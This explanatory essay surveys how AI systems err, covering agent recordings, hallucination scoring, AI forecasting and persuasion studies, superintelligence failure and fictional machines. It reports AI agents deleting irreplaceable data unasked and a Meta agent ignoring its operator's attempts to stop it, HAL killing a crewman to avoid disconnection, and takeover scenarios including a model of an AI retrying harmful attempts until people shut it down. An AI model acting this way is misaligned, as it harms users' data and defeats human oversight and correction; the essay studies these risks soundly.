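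Returning an agent to an earlier point in its task can cause new damage. If the agent has sent a payment since that point, it may send the payment again. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching an identifier to each request, so that the bank can recognise a duplicate. But a language model rewrites the request each time and may change the wording or the details, so the identifiers may not match.

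Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their recordings of agent runs, mostly serious damage to files, data or databases. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and agents acknowledged no risk in 97% of cases. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. It then finished its task, and the test counted the run as a success. Keyword searches missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so finding those required reading the whole run.

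The number is small compared with the 2,518 runs, and two AI judges disagreed most about this part of the study. But it shows why a high success rate can coexist with serious errors. A checker that reads finished runs could have reported the deleted experiment but not recovered it. Irreversible actions need a safeguard beforehand, such as asking a person before deleting data or keeping a copy the agent can't access.

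### Declining to answer

A system can also avoid errors by leaving some questions unanswered. Suppose a model is 99% likely to be right on half its questions and 60% likely on the other half. If it answers everything, it will be right 79.5% of the time. If it answers only the first half, 99% of its answers will be right, but it will cover only half the questions.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models often guess. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to produce text that resembles a huge collection of examples. To produce only true statements, it would in effect have to distinguish them from plausible false ones. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the model generates errors at least about twice as often as it would misclassify statements in a test split evenly between true and false ones.

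Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate how often a new birthday question will be about someone whose birthday wasn't in the text. If the model gives dates as readily as the training text does, it has to guess on about 20% of questions, and nearly all of those guesses will be wrong. This happens even if every statement in the training text is true.

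The result applies only to models straight after this first stage, and only if their probabilities match how often things occur in the text. Kalai and colleagues give an example of a system it doesn't cover, a program with a calculator and a database of answers that says "I don't know" to everything else and so never states a falsehood. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* similarly argues that false answers are avoidable because a model can decline to answer, although accuracy can't reach 100% because some real questions have no available answer.

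Later training could teach models to do this, but the usual tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can only help. Nine of the ten popular tests that the researchers reviewed gave no credit for declining, and the tenth gave only partial credit. They propose a penalty of L points for each wrong answer, stated in the question. A model that is right with probability c can then expect

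c − (1 − c) × L

points from answering and zero from declining, so it should answer only if c is above L/(1 + L). A penalty of 3 makes it worth answering above 75% confidence, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 4,326 short factual questions. All four declined more often when the penalty was higher, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all still scored below zero, which is the score for declining every question. At a penalty of 9, a negative score means that more than a tenth of the answers a model gave were wrong.

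The researchers also had each model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors, but it also reduced the share of questions answered correctly, so the method looked worse on an ordinary test. When the questions stated the penalty for wrong answers, the same method improved every model's score. Stronger models released since then may judge their own limits better.

Declining to answer prevents only the errors that a system can recognise as likely. Comparing two answers will not reveal a mistake they share, and a model that misreads a photo of coffee mugs may be completely confident in its answer.

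Someone also has to handle the questions a system declines. A clinic might accept a program that reads 80% of its scans almost perfectly and passes the rest to a doctor. A shop gains less from an agent that declines to order stock whenever it is unsure what will sell, because the shelf stays empty until someone decides what to order.

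## How far above people a fallible system can rise

A system that still makes some mistakes after checking its work could be slightly better than people or far better, depending on what holds people back. In chess, people are held back mostly by how many positions they can examine, and a program can examine far more. In medical research, they are held back mostly by what isn't yet known, and even a much faster thinker would have to wait for the results of a clinical trial. Writing may leave less room to improve, since readers may already like the best human poems about as much as they could like any poem.

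In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few tasks are like chess. They say machines win at chess because people are slow, and most work doesn't require fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation. When work does require speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow tool for the fast part and people stay in charge. They think many other tasks have high irreducible error, and that people already perform close to the limit it sets.

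They predict from this that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience.

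The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they don't mean a biological limit. Irreducible error can fall when better polls provide more information, and people can improve with training and tools, including AI. They deny that huge amounts of computation give the decisive advantage in forecasting that they give in chess. They think a trained team with fairly simple tools can achieve almost all the accuracy available.

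### AI forecasters against the best people

The best human forecasters, known as superforecasters, set a high standard. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead.

Professional forecasters were still clearly ahead of AI systems in mid-2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the results of four quarterly contests between the two groups on the website Metaculus. A score below zero means the professionals did better.

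| Quarter | AI score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The gap did not appear to narrow over that year. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead of AI, but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

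In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a test called ForecastBench, announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model combine them. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for this system, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. These tests failed to find a difference in accuracy, but they don't show that there is none.

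The comparison also relies on old human forecasts. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, and the Institute estimates statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* says that they worked largely alone in 2024 and rarely updated their forecasts. Teams usually do better than individuals, so the test may underestimate what superforecasters can do. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Institute also warns that its own estimate becomes less reliable over time.

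Another problem is that some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price shows the market's estimate of the probability. A system can do well by copying the price. Good Judgment points out that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than the price. None had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested, which is needed because about 25 of 500 forecasters with no advantage would pass a standard 5% test by luck. A version of Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest.

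This result fits the view that neither people nor machines can add much to a good market price. But it doesn't prove that the price is close to the limit, because a small advantage could take many more questions to detect.

Live competition avoids comparing AI systems with old human forecasts. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, ahead of hundreds of entrants. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state would restrict data centres, and entrants scored more the longer their forecasts stayed close to the truth. The winning system's developer, a Texan called Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

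The final rankings don't show how large the AI's advantage was, and Hindustan Times notes that entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* calls such tournaments more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests, even though its author works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the previous cup.

Some AI developers also report profits from betting. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. If every bet were fair, the chance of multiplying money this much would be at most about 1 in 55,000. But a market with several hundred thousand customers could produce a few such winners by luck if they all bet recklessly, and people are more likely to hear about winners than losers. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, made 6% on $100,000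 in about three months.

Good Judgment argues that superforecasters have better judgment than AI when a market is wrong. It cites a Financial Times comparison of US interest rate forecasts. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's at one point fell below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but one success is weak evidence. Under the Brier score, forecasting 100% instead of 90% improves the result by only 0.01 when the event happens and worsens it by 0.19 when it doesn't, so the bolder forecast improves the average score only if such events happen more than 95% of the time.

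The evidence covers only some kinds of question. The Metaculus Cup looks about four months ahead, and AI forecasters are too new to have been tested properly on questions that take years to resolve. AI also seems worse at conditional questions, such as how a change in policing would affect crime. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Institute found this in a test about a year earlier, and experts there still think AI does worse than top superforecasters on such questions. Governments and companies often need conditional forecasts to choose between policies.

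### AI persuaders against debaters and canvassers

The evidence on persuasion comes from larger and better controlled experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

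The human persuaders included online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid time to prepare. In most groups, the most persuasive people could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI moved them.

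| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed them how much each of their conversations had changed someone's mind and what the AI would have written. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement in persuasion was small enough to be due to chance. The best individual persuader in these experiments moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, while the AI moved them by 13.9.

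The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (an estimated difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way). It also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across both people and AI, those who made more claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

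In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a company that had raised money for this charity for seven years.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The experiments involved only strangers exchanging text, and the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared answers. People might do better face to face, or with an audience who already trusts them.

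### Whether the predictions have failed

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, goes too far on forecasting when it claims that both predictions are "already being falsified". Narayanan and Kapoor said that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, and matching trained people is consistent with that. A proper test would have AI and a team of superforecasters answer the same live questions, with the same time to update their forecasts and with the people limited to simple tools. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but Good Judgment fears that it will repeat the faults of the last one.

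The results do weaken the argument behind the forecasting prediction, because speed seems to matter more than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. *Tetlock Among the Machines* calls it the main advantage of AI forecasters, since half an hour of their research can match a week of a person's. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Speed also makes forecasts cheaper. A superforecaster team can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while FutureSearch's system takes about ten minutes and costs a few dollars. Someone who needs a thousand forecasts within a week would choose the AI even if the two were equally accurate.

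Equal accuracy also doesn't show that either side is near the limit. If a future system did clearly better with the same public information, that would show the superforecasters had not been close to the limit.

Nobody has properly tested the prediction about persuasion, because it concerned people acting against their own interests, and people give up nothing when they change an opinion in a survey. Narayanan and Kapoor had also warned, about an earlier study with a £20 bonus, that giving up a bonus to charity is a poor test because people often donate voluntarily. Their objection applies at least as strongly to a £1 bonus.

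*AI is Not Normal Technology* gives examples with much higher stakes, including suicides that followed conversations with chatbots and an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II that a chatbot may have encouraged. These cases are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. But they don't show how often AI has such an effect, or whether a skilled person would have been less persuasive.

Even so, the claim that people are already near the limit of persuasion looks wrong for written conversations between strangers. The AI did better than world champions who had prepared for weeks, and did so because it was faster. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines can beat people where speed matters, so their mistake was about which tasks those are. They could reply that a canvasser would also be faster with a library of prepared answers, which the experiments didn't allow.

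Another dispute is about which people to compare AI with. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. The critic responds that this is true by definition, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people. A forecaster who copies the AI's answer will always match it. The original prediction avoids this problem by allowing only "simple automated tools", but the later guide counts AI among the tools that can improve human forecasting. If those tools include the best AI forecaster, the prediction becomes almost impossible to refute.

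After losing to the chess program Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person with a computer would beat a computer alone. The critic thinks this stopped being true around 2013. The critic also offers protein structure prediction as a task where people were far below the limit for reasons other than speed. Accuracy had levelled off at about 40% before DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to about 90%. But a protein's structure is a fact that researchers can check, whereas the result of next year's election may depend on events that haven't happened yet. AlphaFold's success is therefore better evidence about how many tasks AI can far exceed people at than about forecasting in particular.

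### Mistakes that nobody can predict

Whether a person should overrule an AI depends on whether they can tell when it is wrong, and a system can be very hard to correct without being perfect. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* explains Yudkowsky's term for this. An agent is "efficient" relative to a person if it never makes a mistake that the person can systematically predict in advance. This has two parts:

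- **Beliefs.** The person can't predict whether the agent's estimates will be too high or too low.
- **Actions.** The person can't think of a plan that would achieve the agent's goals better than the plan it chose.

The stock market is an imperfect example of the first part. Prices are often wrong in hindsight, but hardly anyone can reliably predict that a large company's shares will rise by 10% in the next month.

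Chess shows why an agent can be efficient relative to someone without being perfect. Suppose a program and a novice each look at 100 positions in which exactly one move wins, with these results.

| | Program finds the win | Program misses the win |
|---|---|---|
| **Novice finds the win** | 28 | 2 |
| **Novice misses the win** | 52 | 18 |

The program makes 20 mistakes and the novice makes 70. If the novice overruled the program whenever they disagreed, he would correct two of its mistakes and spoil 52 winning moves. He can do better than the program only if he can recognise in advance the two positions where he is right and the program is wrong. If he can't, the program is efficient relative to him, even though a table of exact answers would reveal all 20 of its mistakes.

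Efficiency is relative to an observer and what that observer knows. Arbital treats a modern chess program as efficient relative to an ordinary player, but not relative to everyone, because a strong player with time to think may still find a better move. A system can also stop being efficient relative to people when they learn something new, as KataGo did when researchers discovered the ring attack. A long record without predictable mistakes therefore doesn't prove that people will never find any.

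A commenter on the Arbital page offers a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. The proof assumes that the system corrects any bias it knows about and that it is better than people at predicting its own mistakes. It would then have already predicted and corrected any mistake that people could predict. The second assumption is the weak one. KataGo is far better than people at Go, but a person who knows the ring attack can predict its mistake before the program does.

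Another commenter argues that efficiency has little to do with how dangerous or useful a system is. An AI that was better than people at many things, but not all, could still transform the economy or cause serious harm. The concept of efficiency is useful mainly as a check on stories in which a brilliant machine overlooks something obvious. If a person can think of a better plan in five minutes, an efficient agent would have thought of it too. But this check works only if the system is efficient at that particular task, and being superhuman at something else doesn't guarantee that.

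### Whether a superintelligence would still fail

One argument that even a superintelligence would make mistakes is based on how people learn skills. People don't become good swimmers just by reading about swimming; they have to get into the water and swim badly at first. Most of what books contain also came from people who tried things and wrote down what happened. An AI attempting something completely new would have no such record to learn from, so it would have to fail before it succeeded. Once it had mastered that task, there would be a harder one, and it would fail at that too.

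The first reply is that knowledge can reduce failures, even if it can't eliminate them. A medical student, for example, doesn't have to repeat every mistake in the history of surgery. Existing data may also contain answers to questions nobody has thought to ask, so a system that reasoned better could learn new skills without new experiments.

Simulation could reduce failures further. A simulation of water can contain millions of molecules that all follow the same rules, so a system needs to learn only a few numbers to predict the behavior of many different volumes of water. The system could then make its mistakes in the simulation. As with the shop and the self-driving cars, simulation works less well when important facts are hidden or people's reactions matter. It would also be a risky way to study a more capable AI, since an accurate simulation of such a system might amount to building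 it.

The more important reply is that a system can keep failing at the hardest things it tries while becoming extremely reliable at everything else. Suppose ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, as in chess ratings, and

odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty)/400)

A system that always takes on tasks as difficult as its ability will fail half of them, however able it becomes. But if it fails a particular task half the time today, its failure rate on that task will fall to 9% if its ability rises by 400 points, to 1% if it rises by 800, and to 0.1% if it rises by 1,200. Both sides can therefore be right, because the system can keep making mistakes on harder tasks while rarely failing the ones it struggles with now.

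Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained a mistake, but people who make such mistakes are still far more capable than chimpanzees. In the same way, a superintelligence might fail to build a new kind of reactor and still easily win a lawsuit or a war.

The formula assumes that failures come only from difficulty, which isn't always true. KataGo's mistake with rings is easy for an amateur to understand, and AI models that solve research-level mathematics can miscount coffee mugs. A system could therefore keep making some simple mistakes as it improves, especially if its training never exposes them.

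People also disagree about how long harder problems will keep coming. Chess must eventually run out of them, because perfect players can't beat each other. A commenter in *Why I'm sceptical of foom* points out that if two superintelligences always draw, no chess program could reach a rating of a million. Another thinks the real world has a ceiling too, but one so high that no AI is likely to come near it for a very long time. Nobody knows how to measure that ceiling. Sotala, drawing on research on human expertise, concludes more cautiously that the limits of prediction don't seem to place a meaningful upper bound on what AI could do.

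### What mistakes mean for risk

If an AI tried to do something harmful, its mistakes could give people a chance to stop it. How much they help depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failed attempt leads people to shut the system down with probability c. If it keeps trying until it succeeds or people stop it, its overall chance of success is

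s / (s + (1 − s) × c)

If the system has a 5% chance of success per attempt, it succeeds overall 5% of the time when people respond to every failure, 10% when they respond to half, and 84% when they respond to one in a hundred. When people respond to half the failures, doubling the chance of success per attempt would raise the overall rate only from 10% to 18%, so in this example how often people respond matters more than the AI's skill.

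Real attempts aren't independent, and a failure might teach the system something or alert people to the danger. A system that expected to be caught might also wait until it was more capable. But the example shows why a system doesn't have to be flawless, or even very competent, to be dangerous.

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (Kendiukhov, 2026) argues that people may not defend themselves competently against artificial superintelligence (ASI). In that case, an AI only slightly better than human experts could develop a dangerous virus slowly, with human helpers and almost in public, while those with the power to intervene were busy or unconvinced. Many stories about AI takeover give the machine extraordinary abilities because they assume a fairly competent human defense.

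The essay supports this with examples of carelessness:

- At OpenAI, a bug reversed the signal that told a model which answers were good. The model learned to write sexually explicit text, and the team noticed only after the training run had finished, because they had been asleep.
- The director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory gave an AI agent access to her email. It began deleting messages and ignored her attempts to stop it, so she had to run to her computer.
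- Another agent at Meta posted advice without approval. An employee followed it, which temporarily gave staff access to sensitive data they weren't authorised to see.

These incidents show that experts make basic mistakes with AI, but in each of the first two, someone noticed and stopped or corrected the problem. They don't show that governments would ignore an AI that was openly trying to kill people. Commenters on the essay also object that an AI of modest ability may be less likely to kill everyone, and that a smaller disaster could damage the chip factories and laboratories that AI development depends on. They add that a near miss might make organisations more careful. Kendiukhov also hopes a near miss would help, and doesn't deny that much more capable systems would be dangerous too.

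Mistakes can also cause harm when nobody intends any. An AI that wanted to help might test a new technology it didn't fully understand, and people might be unable to recognise the mistake beforehand. Greater reliability doesn't necessarily prevent this, because people tend to give reliable systems more important work. If a new system makes a tenth as many mistakes as an old one but each one does a hundred times as much damage, the expected damage is ten times as high.

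An AI that understood this might refuse some of the tasks people gave it. Refusing would prevent an accident only if the AI could recognise that the task was beyond it. Even then, a person who didn't understand the danger might give the same task to a less cautious system.

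## What fiction, the press and experience lead people to expect of machines

People who give an AI system an important job rarely know its error rate, so they judge it partly by what they have heard about machines and partly by the mistakes they happen to see. One old expectation is that errors come from people rather than computers. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) describes how generations of programmers blamed themselves when a program went wrong, because the computer had only followed its instructions. Language models don't fit this expectation, since they learn patterns from billions of documents and their output is partly random.

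### HAL 9000's perfect record

In Stanley Kubrick's 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. HAL tells a television interviewer that no computer in its series has ever made a mistake, and that they are all "foolproof and incapable of error".

Filmsite's *2001* describes how the plot tests this claim. HAL predicts that a part in the ship's antenna will fail within 72 hours. The astronaut Dave Bowman brings the part inside and finds nothing wrong with it. An identical computer on Earth then analyses the same data and concludes that HAL is mistaken.

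Two infallible computers with the same data can't disagree, so both can be infallible only if someone gave one of them bad data or misread the result. HAL blames "human error". HAL has also proposed a fair test: put the part back and see whether it fails. The astronauts agree, and privately decide to disconnect HAL if the part keeps working. HAL reads their lips and kills Bowman's colleague Frank Poole before he can finish the test, so viewers never learn who was right about the antenna.

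HAL makes a smaller mistake in an earlier scene, during a chess game with Poole. HAL announces a winning line, and Poole resigns after a brief look at the board. Filmsite points out that HAL names one of the squares wrongly. Poole doesn't notice, because he expects HAL to be right.

The astronauts go from trusting HAL completely to planning to disconnect it because of one disputed prediction. This isn't foolish, since HAL controls every part of the ship. But a single false alarm would have been a much weaker reason to disconnect HAL if its makers had admitted to one false alarm in a thousand.

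In Arthur C. Clarke's novels, HAL breaks down because it was given contradictory orders to report everything accurately and to hide the purpose of the mission. On that account people did cause the fault, as HAL said, but the crew was no safer for it.

Much older stories follow a similar course. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) mentions a medieval rumour that the scholar Roger Bacon had built a bronze head able to answer any question. Such tales end in mishaps and the head's destruction. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, people worship the machine that keeps them alive until it fails.

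### Asimov's robots and Dick's forecasters

Isaac Asimov wrote about machines that follow their rules correctly and still go wrong. His Three Laws of Robotics require a robot to protect people, obey orders unless this would harm someone, and protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two laws. In *Runaround* (1942), two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to survive. Hours later they find it running in circles around the selenium pool.

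In Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", robots weigh the laws that govern them against each other instead of just ranking them. A man casually orders the robot Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool, so its drive to obey is weak. Its makers had strengthened its drive to protect itself because it was expensive. The danger from gases near the pool grows as Speedy approaches, so it keeps circling at the distance where the two drives balance. One of the men breaks the deadlock by walking into deadly heat, because the law about protecting people outweighs both drives. Speedy has not malfunctioned, but its designers failed to foresee a weak order combined with a serious danger.

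*The Evitable Conflict* (1950), another Asimov story, departs from the usual pattern because its machines prove as infallible as claimed. Four Machines manage the world's economy, and officials worry about small apparent errors such as surplus steel and a delayed canal. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines caused these problems deliberately. They foresaw that some managers who oppose them would ignore their advice, and arranged minor losses so that those managers would lose their influence.

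Calvin's explanation would be hard to test outside a story. If people take good results as evidence that a machine is wise and bad results as evidence that it has a deeper plan, no result can count against the machine. A user can avoid this problem by writing down in advance what would count as a mistake.

In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report* (1956), three people have visions of the future and a machine compares their reports. The police arrest anyone whom at least two of the three predict will commit murder. When the system names the police chief himself, he sees the forecast. The first vision shows him committing the murder. The second takes into account that he has read the first, and shows him changing his mind. The third takes into account that he has read the second, and shows him committing the murder after all. The machine counts the first and third visions as agreeing without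 checking whether they describe the same future. They describe different ones, because reading a forecast changes what the chief will do.

### What stories show, and what they do to beliefs

Writers have a reason to make supposedly infallible machines fail. Stories depend on conflict, and the Royal Society observes that a tale about a perfect world is dull. Kanta Dihal, a researcher on the same project, says in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that if Asimov's laws worked perfectly, there would be no story.

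Researchers have documented the stories themselves fairly well. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope for much longer lives, freedom from work, machines that satisfy their desires, and power over others. They fear losing their identity, becoming redundant, preferring machines to each other, and a machine uprising. None of the eight is about ordinary mistakes. Some of the fears require machines to work very well. For example, machines that often failed at their jobs would make few people redundant.

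There is much less evidence that stories change what people believe. The Royal Society states that narratives affect public confidence, research funding and regulation. It bases this claim on four workshops with more than 150 experts and recommends further research to measure the influence. The Cambridge article reports that a US Navy document referred to Asimov's laws. This shows that officials know the stories, but not that the stories altered a decision.

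In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked 1,078 people in the UK about the eight hopes and fears. Of the respondents, 44% had heard in the media or in conversation that computers might become more powerful than people, and 30% thought it likely. When 622 of them described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, which is consistent with films having influenced them. But only 14 people mentioned a work of fiction, which Cave and colleagues say is too few to draw conclusions from. They also didn't ask how often people expect AI to make mistakes.

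In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people talk to the same chatbot after telling some of them that it cared about them, some that it was manipulative and some that it had no motives. Those who believed it was caring also thought it more trustworthy and better at its job. This shows only that expectations can be changed, because a sentence read just before a conversation is very different from a film seen years ago.

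### Whether fiction is evidence

Yudkowsky warned in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) against treating stories as observations. A screenwriter chooses each event because it works on screen. Even if nine films in ten showed a computer turning on its crew, that would be evidence about audiences, not about how often computers do this. A viewer who knows that a film is invented may still start from its plot and adjust, instead of asking what is likely.

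Sarah Dillon, one of the leaders of the Cambridge project, values fiction more highly. She calls science fiction a body of thought experiments and an important dataset. The two views are compatible if stories serve only to suggest possibilities. *Runaround* can prompt an engineer to ask whether a system will get stuck when two conflicting instructions carry equal weight, but only testing the system can answer that.

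Yudkowsky's warning applies equally to scenarios that forecasters write. Prospect summarises one of the best known, *AI 2027*, in which AI agents surpass people at nearly every task within two years. In one of its endings, an AI releases a biological weapon and armed drones kill the survivors. Critics often object that such stories require the machine to do everything right. The blogger titotal argued in *The first AGI will be a buggy mess* (2022) that complex software always has faults, and that an early general AI would have too many for anyone to assume it could carry out a plan to conquer the world.

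The charge is a good objection to any single detailed story. If a plan has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of working, the whole plan works only 11% of the time. But this rises to 66% if the AI can retry each failed step once without anyone stopping it. A detailed story also describes only one of many routes to the same result, so the total risk is higher than the probability of that story.

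*AI 2027* describes a catastrophe that doesn't require the AI to perform flawlessly. Before the story splits into two endings, researchers find evidence that their AI is working against them. The catastrophe happens in the ending where the people in charge continue anyway. The scenario could still be wrong about how capable the AI would be or how people would react.

### What one error does to trust

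Psychologists have studied how people respond when a real machine makes a mistake. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) reports three experiments with nearly 275 students. The students judged whether photographs of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with advice from either a machine or another person. They rated the machine more highly in questionnaires, but they were more likely to ignore useful advice when it came from the machine.

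The researchers suggested that this happens because people have a "perfect automation schema", an expectation that machines perform almost perfectly. People expect each other to make errors, but a machine's error contradicts the schema, so it attracts more attention and damages trust more.

A sharp loss of trust can even follow logically from a wrong starting belief. Suppose Anna and Ben both expect a new machine to get 5% of its answers wrong. Anna thinks all such machines are about this accurate. Ben thinks nine in ten are perfect and the tenth gets half its answers wrong. After a single error, Anna still expects 5%, but Ben concludes that this machine is one of the faulty ones and expects 50%.

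Ben's belief fits some machines better than others. A pocket calculator that gives one wrong sum is probably broken, but he can learn very little from a wrong weather forecast, because even the best possible forecaster would often be wrong.

In later experiments with the same task, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) found that students who had seen the machine make errors distrusted it even when it was reliable. Explaining why it might make errors restored their trust, but also increased trust when it wasn't warranted.

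### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people would give up money to avoid a machine that had made mistakes. In most of its five experiments, participants used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. In the others, participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model did the same tasks.

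Some participants first watched the model make predictions, some watched a person do so (in several experiments, they made the predictions themselves), some watched both and some watched neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future predictions or the person's. People's errors were about 15% to 29% larger than the model's in predicting students' success, and nearly twice as large in ranking the states.

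People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had just watched it do better than the person. After seeing both make mistakes, they lost confidence in the model faster. Many of those mistakes were unavoidable, since an application form can't reveal who will fall ill or lose interest in the course.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions, even by only a few points.

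Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported what looks like the opposite result in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. They measured how far each participant moved towards the advice:

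weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

People gave advice more weight when it was labelled as an algorithm's than when it was labelled as people's, with averages of 0.45 and 0.30. A weight of 0.45 means that someone who guesses 150 pounds and is then told 170 settles on 159. The pattern also held for forecasts about pop songs and romantic attraction. Professional forecasters, however, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate.

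The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst and colleagues found the strongest aversion among people who had. Both results fit the idea that people start with high expectations of machines and lower them quickly. The preference for the algorithm was also weaker when the alternative was the participant's own judgment instead of a stranger's.

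Whether people prefer an AI or a person also depends on the kind of decision. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or AI Appreciation?*, combined 163 studies and found that people preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than a person and that the decision didn't need to take account of their individual circumstances. Otherwise they preferred a person. Someone might therefore want an AI to check a parcel for explosives and a doctor to discuss a diagnosis, without having any general opinion about machines.

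### Judging language models by human standards

A language model's mistakes are harder to interpret than a forecasting formula's, because the model talks like a person. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders argue, in Hackaday's summary, that people tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge or when they are tired or bored, and that organisations have developed checks suited to this pattern. They contrast this with language models, which can make mistakes in any subject and may sound just as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

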